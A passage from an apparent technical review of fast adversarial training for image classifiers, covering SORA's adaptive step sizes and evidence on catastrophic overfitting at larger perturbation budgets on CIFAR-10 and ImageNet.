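and limits $\alpha^*$ to a set maximum. If the gradient hasn't changed, $v$ is 1 and the step can be as long as the maximum allows. If the slope has reversed, $v$ is negative and the step shrinks. In the earlier example of a loss that peaks halfway along an FGSM step, the slope at the end is exactly the opposite of the slope at the start. This gives $v = -1$ and $\alpha^* = \alpha_0/2$, which is where the peak lies.

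SORA then draws a random step between 0 and $\alpha^*$ for each pixel, so the network can't adapt to one step size. It does use some history, but $v$, a running average over batches, is a single number for the whole dataset instead of an array for every image. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented collapse on a range of datasets and architectures with the same settings.

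### Larger budgets

*FastAT Benchmark* and Pan both use ε = 8 and networks of about ResNet-18's size, so their results don't show whether the alternatives would work in the settings where FGSM-MEP failed. At larger budgets, some of the evidence favours using accumulated history. In 2023, Jia and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at budgets of up to 16. NuAT, which uses random starts, collapsed at 14, but their own method, which uses weighted momentum and weight averaging, did not.

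ImageNet is another case, since a budget of 8 is demanding there. In 2022, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-50 either with random starts or with FGSM-BP, which reuses the previous batch's perturbations. At ε = 2, the two methods' accuracies under 50-step PGD were within half a point of each other. At ε = 8, accuracy was 0% with random starts and 14.33% with FGSM-BP. Again, only FGSM-BP had the penalty, so this experiment cannot show whether the penalty or the reused perturbations prevented the collapse.
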